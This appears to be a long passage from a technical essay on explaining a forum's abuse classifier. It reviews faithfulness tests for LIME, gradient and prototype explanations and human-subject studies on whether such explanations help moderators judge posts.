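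Koulogeorge and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as minor, which is fair for two of the three designs they tested. The third, ProtoTex, lost 2.9 points on average and much more in some cases. With BERT-base, its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 82.0% on one inference task and from 66.7% to 53.0% on another with two classes, where guessing would score about 50%. Developers should therefore measure accuracy again after moving the prototypes, and probably move them during training so that the other weights can adjust.

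Prototype networks can also imitate a classifier that someone else controls. Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2026), in *Making Sense of LLM Decisions*, train one to reproduce the labels that a large language model assigns. The network splits a text into sentences, compares each with the prototypes and adds up the results. Its label matched the language model's 89.6% of the time on average across several models and four datasets, but only 70.2% of the time for one Llama model on one dataset.

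This is a surrogate model, like LIME's, but it covers a whole task instead of a single text. The prototypes explain the surrogate's own label, which may not be the label the language model gave. Even when the two labels match, the language model may have reached its label differently.

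## Testing whether the highlighted words are the ones the model uses

Word highlighting is easier to test than a list of training posts. If the display colours "ref" dark red, the developers can change the word, run the classifier again and compare the scores, without retraining. It is hard to decide which change to make and what result to expect if the explanation is good. In their survey, Madsen and colleagues found no consensus on how to measure whether an explanation reflects what the model uses, and the common tests can give different answers.

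### Deleting the highlighted words

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark built from seven text datasets, proposed two scores for a set of highlighted words. Comprehensiveness is how far the probability of the predicted class falls when we delete those words:

comprehensiveness = f(text) − f(text without the highlighted words)

Sufficiency is how far the probability falls when we keep only those words:

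sufficiency = f(text) − f(highlighted words alone)

A faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness and a sufficiency score close to zero. For "The ref was a clown again tonight", which the classifier calls abusive with a probability of 0.88, the scores might be as follows (the other probabilities are invented):

| Highlighted words | f without them | f of them alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
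|---|---|---|---|---|
| ref, clown | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| clown | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| again, tonight | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.78 |
| all seven words | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

"Ref" and "clown" do well on both scores, while "again" and "tonight" do badly on both. In the last row, a display that colours every word gets the best scores but explains nothing, so comparisons between methods are fair only if each method highlights the same number of words.

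Redundant evidence within a post causes a different problem. Suppose "You useless idiot" scores 0.95 and still scores 0.90 without "idiot", because "useless" is enough. Highlighting "idiot" would then have a comprehensiveness of only 0.05, although the word alone might score 0.93, which would give a sufficiency of 0.02. When both measures are this low, the post probably contains other evidence for the same label.

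LIME has an advantage in deletion tests because it chooses words by deleting them. For short posts, the developers could optimise comprehensiveness directly. A seven-word post has only 21 pairs of words, so they could try every pair and highlight the one that scores highest. This is reasonable if "the classifier uses this word" means only that deleting the word changes the classifier's score.

### Posts with missing words

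"The was a again tonight" is unlike anything in the forum's training set. Its low score might mean that the classifier has lost its evidence of abuse, or only that it gives low scores to garbled text, perhaps because most garbled posts in the training set were harmless typing mistakes.

This objection applies even more strongly to sufficiency, because it keeps only a few words. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which models stayed confident after most of their input was removed, even when the remaining words made no sense to people.

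It helps a little to compare the effect of deleting the highlighted words with the effect of deleting the same number of random words. If random deletions lower the score just as much, the highlighted words are no more important than the others. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because deleting a noun can garble a sentence more than deleting "again".

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues suggested testing the highlighted words by retraining the model. The researcher removes those words from the whole dataset, trains a new model on what is left, and checks whether accuracy falls more than it does after removing random words. The new model is trained on texts with gaps, so the gaps alone should not cause errors.

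In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) object that retraining takes a lot of computation, tests a different model from the one in use, and leaks the correct label. The label can leak because the choice of words to remove can depend on it, so the gaps may reveal it. Redundancy is again a problem, because a retrained model can learn to rely on "useless" once "idiot" has been removed. Its accuracy then stays high even if the original model relied on "idiot". Madsen and colleagues had earlier reduced this problem by removing a few words at a time and recomputing the highlights after each round.

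Madsen and colleagues' newer solution is to fine-tune the classifier on masked texts, so that masked inputs are normal for it. BERT-like models are usually pretrained with only 12% or 15% of tokens masked, and fine-tuning may erase what they learned about the mask token. Madsen and colleagues leave half of each batch of training texts intact. For each text in the other half, they pick a random masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask that share of its tokens.

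One way to test an explanation is to mask the top-ranked tokens, say 10% of the text, recompute the ranking, mask another 10%, and continue until nothing is left. The explanation counts as faithful if the model's performance falls below its level under random masking. A statistical test at each step checks whether the masked texts produce unusual embeddings inside the network. This test can detect unusual inputs but cannot prove that inputs are normal.

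Madsen and colleagues applied this to RoBERTa on 16 datasets with nine ways of scoring words. Methods that mask words were generally more faithful than gradient methods, and consistently more faithful than they were with ordinary fine-tuning. LIME also depends on how the classifier responds to missing words, so it would probably benefit too, as long as it masks words instead of deleting them.

This is the best of the replies for a forum that trains its own classifier, because it tests the same classifier that labels the posts. It also gives a fully masked post a clear meaning, since the classifier should then return roughly the share of abusive posts in the training set. A forum already using a classifier would have to fine-tune it again and check that it still labels ordinary posts as well as before.

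### Planting a cue

Deletion tests have no known correct answer to compare against, because nobody knows which words a real classifier uses. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) created one in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* by planting a cue that decides the label.

They used short film-review sentences, long film reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. To each dataset they added 20% more examples, made by copying real texts, inserting invented tokens and setting the label according to the tokens. They planted three kinds of cue:

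- **Single token:** one token means class 0 and another means class 1.
- **Token in context:** these tokens determine the label only if a third token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

For the last two, they also inserted just one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that a single token would not be enough to predict the label.

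They then fine-tuned BERT and trained an LSTM, an older type of network, on each modified dataset. Every model correctly classified at least 99.7% of new texts containing the cue, while models trained on the original data got 50%, the same as guessing. The models trained on modified data must therefore have been using the planted tokens. Results were very similar when the cue contradicted the text's original label, which rules out help from the other words.

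A faithful method should rank the planted tokens first. The table gives the share of planted tokens among each method's top one or two words, averaged over the three datasets. For a two-token cue, a method that always found only one of the two tokens would score 0.50.

| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
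| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.80 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.99 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

LIME was very good at finding a single token but much less reliable with two, often ranking one first and the other far down. With the context cue in long film reviews, a reader would have had to check LIME's top 97 tokens, on average, to find both, but only the top two with gradient length.

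In BERT, the gradient for a token is a vector of 768 numbers, and the results depend heavily on how a method turns that vector into one score. Using the vector's length nearly always found the cue, while using the mean of its numbers found it less than half the time, presumably because positive and negative numbers cancel out. Pezeshkpour and colleagues used the mean in their tests of training-feature attribution, so ordinary gradient highlighting might have come closer to their combined methods if they had used the length.

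Gradient length is never negative, however, so it can't show whether "clown" counts for or against "abusive". The forum could use gradient length to choose the words, then delete each one to see which way it counts. That would take one backward pass and a few queries instead of thousands.

LIME's scores also depended on its settings. On toxic comments with a single planted token, its score in BERT rose from 0.67 with 100 copies to 0.98 with 1,000, and more copies helped little. For two-token cues, replacing words with BERT's token for unknown words gave an average score of 0.75, compared with 0.69 for masking them and 0.66 for deleting them. Bastings and colleagues suggest that the model sees some unknown-word tokens during fine-tuning but no mask tokens. All of these results come from a single run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

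An invented token that always determines the label is a much more reliable cue than "ref", which occurs in many harmless posts. A method that misses the invented token should not be trusted to find "ref", but finding the invented token is only weak evidence that it would find "ref" too. Even within the experiment, success on one kind of cue did not guarantee success on another. Gradient × input found every single-token cue in the LSTM but scored only 0.35 on the context cue in long film reviews.

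Sun describes newer kinds of highlighting that score pairs of tokens or longer spans, which could show a two-word cue as one unit.

### Five properties at once

Atanasova and colleagues compared LIME with gradient methods, a sampled version of Shapley values, and occlusion, which removes one word at a time. They tested BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network on natural language inference, film reviews and the sentiment of tweets, training each model five times with different random seeds.

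They measured five properties of each method. Two compare its scores with the words that people had marked as important and with the model's confidence. Two others measure consistency, which means that similar internal activations should come with similar explanations, both across copies of a model given the same text and across texts given to one model. The fifth is faithfulness. To measure it, they masked 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the words, in order of importance, and calculated the area under the performance curve. A smaller area means that performance fell sooner.

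| Method, on BERT | Inference | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 56 | 49 | 56 |
| LIME | 48 | 59 | 42 |
| Shapley sampling | 56 | 66 | 53 |
| Occlusion | 55 | 69 | 52 |
| Gradient, length | 38 | 49 | 39 |
| Gradient × input, length | 37 | 50 | 37 |
| Gradient × input, mean | 57 | 64 | 56 |

LIME came between the better gradient methods and Shapley sampling on all three tasks. On film reviews, it did worse than random scores, and no method in the table clearly beat random scores. The reviews averaged 835 tokens, so this is a poor result for anyone who wants to highlight words in long documents. LIME's scores were also unstable, with standard deviations of 8 to 14 points across the five copies of BERT.

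The mean of gradient × input ranks words in the same order as the gradient × input method of Bastings and colleagues, and this ranking did badly on BERT in both studies. Gradient length did well in both, at least on short texts. The two studies used different tests, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence for gradient length on BERT-size classifiers.

Averaged over all five properties, LIME was the best method for BERT on the inference task, with 0.81 out of 1, and for the convolutional network on tweets. For the LSTM on film reviews, it scored 0.23, below the 0.34 for random scores. These averages are of limited use to the forum because they mix faithfulness with agreement with people. LIME and Shapley sampling were among the best at reflecting the model's confidence, as we might expect from methods that measure changes in the model's output.

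Occlusion did badly in the experiments of Atanasova and colleagues, but methods that mask words did best in those of Madsen and colleagues. The most likely reason is that Madsen and colleagues fine-tuned their models on masked text, while Atanasova and colleagues used ordinary classifiers. Gradients may have done better in the Atanasova study partly because the other methods rely on text with missing words, which was unusual input for those classifiers. This is a guess, since the models and datasets also differed, but the forum may find that gradients no longer do best after masked fine-tuning.

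### Why agreement with people is a different test

Many studies ask people to mark the words that justify a label and then count how many of those words a method also highlights. DeYoung and colleagues include such a measure in *ERASER* but treat it as measuring plausibility, because it doesn't establish whether the model relied on those words.

If the classifier uses "ref" as a spurious cue, a method that correctly highlights it scores lower when its highlights are compared with people's. Atanasova and colleagues found that models with high faithfulness scores did not necessarily agree closely with people, or vice versa.

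*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) trains a small network to predict which tokens people would mark. For each token, the network's input is 24 numbers from the last layer of BERT-base, which measure how strongly each of the 12 attention heads connects the CLS token to that token and that token to the CLS token. Mihaila trained the network on two tasks and tested it on a third, using the F1 score to measure agreement with human-marked words.

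| Method | Film-review sentences | Grammar errors | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| LIME | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.290 |
| SHAP | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.276 |
| Best existing method | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| Mihaila's network | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

LIME nearly matched the best existing method on film-review sentences but was no better than chance on hate speech. None of the existing methods beat random choice on grammar errors.

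Mihaila argues that plausibility is the more principled standard where the stakes are high, partly because deletion tests produce unusual inputs. But plausibility doesn't show which words the model used, which is what the reviewer is asking. The network learned to highlight what annotators highlight, and annotators would rarely mark "ref", so it would tend to leave that cue uncoloured even if BERT relied on it. Mihaila also trained and tested the network only on texts that BERT had classified correctly, which leaves out the mistakes that most need explaining. The comparison therefore can't show whether LIME is a good guide to what a classifier uses.

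### Masks learned by another network

Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026), in *What You Read is What You Classify*, also train a second network, but theirs hides parts of the input without changing the label. For each token, this network outputs a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the token's vector. Training rewards masks that preserve the correct label, hide as much as possible, and leave so little evidence in the hidden parts that the classifier becomes uncertain.

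They tested this on a transformer with 50 million weights that classifies DNA sequences. The results amount to sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests for a whole dataset.

| Input | Accuracy, 4 broad groups | Accuracy, 1,878 genera |
|---|---|---|
| Full sequence | 99.1% | 71.7% |
| Masked sequence | 98.4% | 69.9% |
| Inverted mask | 46.7% | 5.7% |
| Mask rounded to 0 or 1 | 76.4% | 40.9% |

The first three rows look excellent, but the mask values averaged 0.73, so most of the sequence was still largely visible. When Berman and colleagues rounded the values so that each token was either fully shown or fully hidden, accuracy fell sharply. A display with only two shades would therefore leave out much of what the classifier needs. The forum should test the highlights as reviewers see them. If the display colours three words, the developers should delete exactly those three.

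### What the impossibility results rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves limits on what scores of this kind can tell us when the method that produces them is complete and linear, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients are. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on some set of baseline inputs. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

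The problem is easiest to see with a single feature, where completeness forces the feature's score to equal the output minus the baseline average. If the output is 0.9 and the average is 0.5, the score is 0.4, whether the output would rise, fall or stay flat as the feature increases slightly from its current value.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with many features, for any class of models flexible enough to include ordinary neural networks. For any score a feature could have, and any way the output could respond to small changes in that feature, some model has both. Someone who knows only the score therefore isn't guaranteed to predict the model's response better than by random guessing. A positive score doesn't mean that increasing the feature raises the output, and a score of zero doesn't mean that the feature has no effect.

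The theorem assumes continuous features, though Bilodeau and colleagues say that it extends to discrete ones with more than a few values. It therefore applies most directly to Integrated Gradients, which works on the numbers in a word's vector. It applies less directly to SHAP, which treats each word as either present or absent, but SHAP's misleading score for "good" in "not good" is a similar mistake.

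The theorem doesn't cover LIME or plain gradients. In experiments with neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. LIME and gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no better than guessing on the images. None of the experiments used text.

Despite the theorem, scores can be reliable for simple models, such as linear ones, and gradients correctly describe the effect of a small enough change. Most usefully, anyone can query the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues show that enough queries will reveal whether a feature matters, and estimate that about 20,000 would detect over 90% of the cases in one example with ten continuous features. Testing words is much easier, since the developers need only one extra query to learn whether deleting "ref" changes the label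 of a post.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose "red" and "card" nearly always appear together in the forum's posts. Training could then produce two equally accurate classifiers, one relying mainly on "red" and the other on "card". A ranking that stays the same for both must be wrong about one of them, unless it leaves the two words unordered. The result still allows a faithful explanation of the one classifier the forum uses, but the developers should expect the colours to change when they retrain, even if accuracy stays the same.

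### Tests for the forum's own classifier

Sun argues that no single measure is enough for every task, and the disagreement between these studies supports that. Apart from the DNA model, the studies used BERT-size or older networks, so their rankings may not hold for a classifier built from a large language model.

The developers should start with a planted cue, because the correct answer is known. They would fine-tune a second copy of the classifier on posts with an invented word, check that it learned the cue, and see how often each method ranks that word first. They should then repeat the test with a pair of words, where LIME is weaker. At the speeds Yousefiramandi and Cooney measured, running LIME on 200 test posts, with 5,000 copies of each, would take about 8 hours with BERT and 6 days with Llama, while computing gradient length would take minutes.

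For the methods that pass, the developers can then run deletion tests on the classifier in use, preferably after masked fine-tuning. They should report comprehensiveness and sufficiency separately for short and long posts, next to the results for the same number of random words. If the highlights do no better than random words on long posts, as happened with film reviews, the forum shouldn't show them on those posts.

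If the forum already suspects the model relies on a certain word, such as "ref", replacing it with "linesman" is a better test than deleting it. The edited post is still an ordinary sentence, so a large drop in its score would be hard to attribute to missing words.

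## What people can do with these explanations

A highlight can pass every deletion test and still be no help to the reviewer who has to judge the post. Finding out takes experiments with people, and researchers have mostly given them one of four tasks. On the forum, the tasks would look like this:

| Task | What the person does | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the model | Guesses the classifier's label for a new post | The guess matches the classifier, even when the classifier is wrong |
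| Catching errors | Sees a post, its predicted label and an explanation, and judges the label | The person accepts correct labels and rejects wrong ones |
| Choosing a model | Compares explanations from two classifiers and picks one | The chosen classifier does better on new posts |
| Deciding together | Labels the post with the classifier's help | The final label is correct |

An explanation that helps people with one task may not help them with another. A developer who learns that the classifier reacts to "ref" can predict its labels better, but a reviewer still has to decide whether a given post is abusive.

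### Predicting the classifier's label

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, had 32 students predict a model's output before and after seeing explanations. Some students took part twice, so there were 39 tests. The study used two models, an LSTM that labelled film-review sentences as positive or negative with 81% accuracy and a second model that predicted people's income from personal records.

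In the first kind of test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated their predictions. The model was wrong on half of the inputs, so a student who always gave the correct label would have scored 50%. In the second kind, students predicted how the model would label an edited version of an input, first without and then with an explanation of the original prediction.

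On film reviews, students averaged 62.7% before seeing any explanations. The ratings, out of 7, are for how well an explanation showed the model's reasons.

| Explanation | What it shows | Change in accuracy, in points | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Weighted words | +1.0 ± 9.6 | 4.8 |
| Anchor | Words that together nearly fix the prediction | +1.7 ± 9.4 | 3.9 |
| Prototype | A similar case and the words that matter for the match | +3.7 ± 9.7 | 4.5 |
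| Decision boundary | Edits that lead to the opposite label | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 3.9 |
| Composite | All four | +3.8 ± 11.1 | 4.5 |

None of these changes is clearly different from zero. The composite is closest to the forum's combined display, and its true effect could be anything from a 7-point loss to a 15-point gain.

LIME raised scores on the personal records by 11 points, and prototypes raised students' scores at predicting the effect of edits by 9.5 points across both kinds of data. But these were the only significant results in twenty comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one. The prototypes also came from a classifier that uses them to make its decisions, so this result is weak evidence about whether showing neighbours beside an ordinary classifier would help.

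Students told Hase and Bansal that they struggled to remember what they had learned from the examples. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) therefore mixed practice with testing and let people experiment. They recruited 173 crowdworkers and used hotel reviews, half genuine and half fake, which people can barely tell apart. Most participants worked with a BERT classifier that was right 89.8% of the time, and the rest with a logistic regression.

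For each review, participants guessed the model's label, then had three minutes to edit the text so that the model became less confident. They could change "My husband and I" to "We", but not the experience that the review described. In the 20 practice reviews, most groups saw highlighted words that updated as they typed. In the 10 test reviews, nobody did. These are the results for BERT, with about 25 people in each group:

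| Shown during practice | Correct guesses of BERT's label | Test reviews whose label they changed | Average fall in confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
| Word weights from a linear imitator | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| The same, plus a list of 40 cue words | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

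Arora and colleagues trained the imitator, a linear model, on BERT's labels for 13,700 other hotel reviews. The cue words were the 20 with the largest weights for each class. Only the group that saw this list did clearly better than the control group on the test reviews, but it was no better at guessing BERT's label.

Participants did pay attention to LIME. The first word they replaced was among the top fifth of highlighted words 67% of the time. But editing the words LIME highlighted lowered BERT's confidence less than editing those highlighted by Integrated Gradients or the imitator. LIME also explains one review at a time, so participants had to work out for themselves what would carry over to the next review, whereas the list showed them directly.

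The forum's developers could make such a list in minutes by running the classifier on unlabelled posts and fitting a logistic regression to its output. They would probably learn more about the classifier's behavior from it than from a long series of LIME displays. But they should keep the list private, because this experiment also shows how well such a list helps people get text past a classifier.

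If the forum uses a language model to assign labels, it can also prompt the model to explain them. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked people to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, using 50 yes/no questions with seven follow-ups each. People predicted better after reading GPT-4's explanation of its answer to the original question. Such an explanation often states a fact that is also relevant to the follow-up, but an explanation of the label "abusive" may be less likely to do so.

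### Catching errors

Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tested whether choosing neighbours differently helps people notice a model's mistakes. They used images rather than text, showing 98 English-speaking participants handwritten digits in the Kannada script, which they were unlikely to know. A convolutional network had misclassified half of the 36 test digits. Participants saw each digit with three training images from the predicted class and rated whether the prediction was correct.

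One group saw ordinary nearest neighbours from a twin system, which weights each feature by its contribution. The other saw neighbours chosen by the new method, which runs LIME on many training images to find the regions that matter for each class. It then drops regions that have little effect across the class and picks the training images that best match the class's median image in the remaining regions.

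| | Ordinary neighbours | Feature-guided neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 65% | 70% |
| Rating of wrong predictions (5 = surely correct) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Rating of right predictions | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Seconds per digit | 15.7 | 12.9 |

The new method made people more suspicious of wrong predictions without making them doubt right ones. Trust, satisfaction and the perceived helpfulness of the examples didn't change significantly. Every group saw examples, so the study can't show whether ordinary neighbours helped.

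Typical examples probably helped because they make a mismatch obvious. If the network classifies a strange digit as a 4, the digit's nearest neighbours may be equally strange 4s, while three standard 4s show that it looks wrong. This approach is harder to apply to abusive posts, because a threat and a sarcastic insult have no useful average. The developers could instead show a few typical posts for each kind of abuse, but they would need to test that separately.

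### Choosing between models

The original trials of LIME tested whether people could spot a classifier that had learned the wrong thing. Ribeiro and colleagues compared their support vector machine for messages about Christianity and atheism with a second one, trained after they had removed many of the spurious cues by hand. The first was more accurate on held-out newsgroup messages (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on 1,638 web pages about the same two subjects (57.3% against 69.0%).

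Crowdworkers compared the two classifiers' explanations for six messages, with up to six highlighted words in each, and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. People were good at finding the better classifier in all four settings, each with 100 people. They did better with LIME than with a simpler method that deletes the most important words one by one. They also did much better when an algorithm picked messages that together covered many important words than when the messages were picked at random.

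No group saw the messages without highlights, although the messages alone would probably not have helped people much in choosing a classifier. Cues such as "Posting" were also easy to recognise. "Ref" would be harder, because it appears in many real insults.

In a second trial, crowdworkers marked words that the worse classifier should ignore, and Ribeiro and colleagues retrained it without those words. After three rounds, which took a person about 11 minutes in total, the classifiers were considerably more accurate on the web pages. The participants knew nothing about machine learning and had never seen those pages.

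For the third trial, which used images, the researchers deliberately trained a classifier on wolves in snow and huskies without snow. They then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including two mistakes. Ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Some might have noticed the snow just by looking a second time, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large change. The study of planted cues in film reviews suggests a similar effect for BERT, but it included only nine students.

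### Deciding together

Reviewers on the forum need to label posts correctly, not predict the classifier's output or compare it with another classifier. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, studied this kind of decision with the same hotel reviews that Arora and colleagues later used. Their model was a linear support vector machine with 87% accuracy. For each kind of help, 80 crowdworkers judged 20 reviews each.

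| Help | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 51.1% |
| Predicted label | 61.9% |
| Predicted label and two similar training reviews | 69.7% |
| Predicted label and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| Predicted label and a statement that the model is 87% accurate | 74.6% |

The two similar reviews were the genuine one and the fake one closest to the review being judged. When people did not see the predicted label, highlights helped them only slightly and similar reviews did not help significantly. Every group did worse than the model alone.

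Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *What can AI do for me?*, tested highlights and training examples together in Quizbowl, a quiz where the question appears word by word and players can interrupt to answer. Players gain ten points for a right answer and lose five for a wrong one. A linear search model found the most similar past question or Wikipedia page and suggested its answer. Players saw a random combination of three aids: the model's top guesses with scores, highlighted words in the question, and excerpts from the training documents behind the top guess.

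The researchers recruited 40 quiz enthusiasts as experts and 40 crowdworkers as novices. They analysed 1,983 answers from 30 of the experts and 600 answers from 30 of the novices. Highlights helped the experts most, and excerpts helped the novices most. Showing both helped the experts further but not the novices, who may have had too much to read. However, the experts competed against each other while the novices played alone, which could explain part of the difference between the groups.

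Showing people training examples may lead them to reject a correct answer. In one case, the model correctly suggested Copernicus, but three experts rejected the answer, perhaps because of the "not" in the excerpt, which said that the preface to his book "was not actually by him". The model had only matched words, but the players read the excerpt for its meaning, and reviewers will read the forum's table of similar posts the same way.

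Explanations help less when people can already do the task. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalyses data from Lai and Tan and from a study by Bansal and colleagues, in which people judged whether product reviews were positive. Highlights raised accuracy on fake hotel reviews by about 10 points compared with showing only the model's prediction. On the product reviews, four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points, because they added little to what people could see by reading the review. Explanations will probably help the forum's moderators little with plain insults, which they can recognise by reading, but may help more with coded language.

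Warren (2026) found in *Show me the evidence* that people checking an AI system's verdicts on factual claims relied on the underlying evidence in every condition, but looked at it less often when they also had a prose explanation. For a forum reviewer, the equivalent evidence is the thread around the post, and a link to that thread may be more useful than another explanation.

### Trust without better judgement

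Lai and Tan also highlighted random words. People shown random highlights followed the model's label 73.4% of the time, significantly more often than people who saw only the label. People shown real highlights followed it 78.7% of the time. In the reanalysis by Guo and colleagues, random highlights raised accuracy by 7 points, so most of the 10-point gain from real highlights may not depend on which words were highlighted.

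Some algebra shows how this can happen. Let a be the share of the model's correct labels that people accept, and b the share of its wrong labels that they accept. With a model that is right 87% of the time,

share followed = 0.87a + 0.13b

accuracy = 0.87a + 0.13(1 − b)

For real highlights, these values are 0.787 and 0.725, which means people accepted about 79% of the correct labels and 74% of the wrong ones. Lai and Tan did not find this difference significant. People's decisions improved mainly because they followed a good model more often.

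This is a serious problem for the forum, where reviewers mostly see posts the classifier is unsure about. If the classifier is right on only 60% of those posts, reviewers who accept labels at the same rates will be right about 58% of the time (0.6 × 0.79 + 0.4 × 0.26). Moderators working without the classifier could easily do better.

Numbers can have a similar effect. People followed the model more when told it was 50% accurate, which is no better than a coin toss, than when told nothing about its accuracy. The effect disappeared when Lai and Tan added that the model "is correct 5 out of 10 times". The forum's display should therefore give the classifier's record on similar posts as a count.

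In the quiz, novices without help answered much later than experts. With help, they answered about as early as experts, but less accurately. Feng and Boyd-Graber conclude that novices trusted the model too much, while experts could ignore its bad suggestions.

Later studies have also found over-reliance, though mostly on non-text tasks. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes two from 2023. In an income prediction study, people tended to rely more on a wrong model when they saw feature-based explanations. In a stock trading study, example-based explanations had the worst effect when the model was wrong but confident. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) reports that people who trusted a system more did not necessarily rely on it more appropriately. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025)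 combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust, which is good only where the system deserves that trust.

In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), people identifying fake reviews found highlighted words arbitrary and hard to interpret, and found explanations in sentences clearer and more convincing. Reviewers would probably also like a fluent paragraph about why a post is abusive, but it could make a wrong label harder for them to reject.

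### Why helping people doesn't establish faithfulness

Random highlights improved people's decisions despite containing no information about the model. The feature-guided neighbours helped people catch errors, although they were further from the new image than ordinary neighbours were. The formula that ranks the feature-guided neighbours doesn't include the new image, so the image affects the choice only through the predicted class and any shortlist of candidates. These neighbours therefore illustrate a class well but are poor evidence of how the network processed the new image.

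Faithful highlights don't always help people much. The highlights in Lai and Tan's study came directly from the weights of a linear model, so they were about as faithful as highlights can be, but they barely helped when people weren't shown the predicted label.

Guo and colleagues give a general reason for this gap. Software computes an explanation from the text and the model's prediction, so an ideal reader who had both, and knew how they relate to the correct label, would learn nothing more from the explanation. Any benefit comes from helping real people use information they would otherwise miss, and that depends on the people and the task as well as the explanation.

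### Planning a test

The forum should test its own moderators on the decision they make in their work, because novices and experts used the same aids differently. It should first run a pilot without explanations. If moderators already label 95% of the posts correctly, explanations can raise their accuracy only slightly.

The main test needs at least three groups of people. One sees only the predicted label, one sees the label with the real explanation, and one sees the label with a fake explanation that looks the same, such as random highlights or random training posts with matching labels. We can conclude that the content of the explanation helped only if the group with real explanations does better than the group with fake ones.

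The developers should report how often each group accepts correct labels and how often it accepts wrong ones, because overall accuracy can hide over-trust. This affects the number of participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accepted wrong labels from 74% to 64%, each group needs about

16 × 0.69 × 0.31 / 0.10² ≈ 342

judgements of wrongly labelled posts. In Lai and Tan's design, 80 people judging 20 reviews each would meet only about 208 wrong labels. If the forum chose posts so that half of the labels were wrong, about 35 moderators per group would be enough, or somewhat more because one person's judgements tend to be alike. Moderators may become more suspicious when they meet so many errors, so a shorter follow-up with the normal error rate would be a sensible check.

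Developers testing whether they can predict the classifier should use different posts from the ones they saw explained, because LIME's weights can reveal the label. They should also measure performance instead of asking people which display they like. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people's ratings predicted whether an explanation had helped them.

Language models are cheaper than moderators, but they are unreliable substitutes. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had four language models predict the output of text classifiers. Three improved only slightly with explanations, including LIME's, and the fourth did not show this pattern. On several datasets, the models scored above 70% from the task description and class names alone, apparently by solving the task themselves. When the researchers hid the class names, a fake explanation that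 revealed the hidden name beat every real explanation of the same type.

Poché and colleagues recommend using several language models and many of the classifier's errors, with a fake explanation of this kind as a baseline. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to predict the answers of question-answering models. Highlighted sentences helped GPT-5-mini more than other highlights did, but rewriting the evidence in fluent prose did not reliably help. The forum could use such a simulation to choose between displays before recruiting anyone, but it would still need to test the display with moderators to find out whether they trust it too much.
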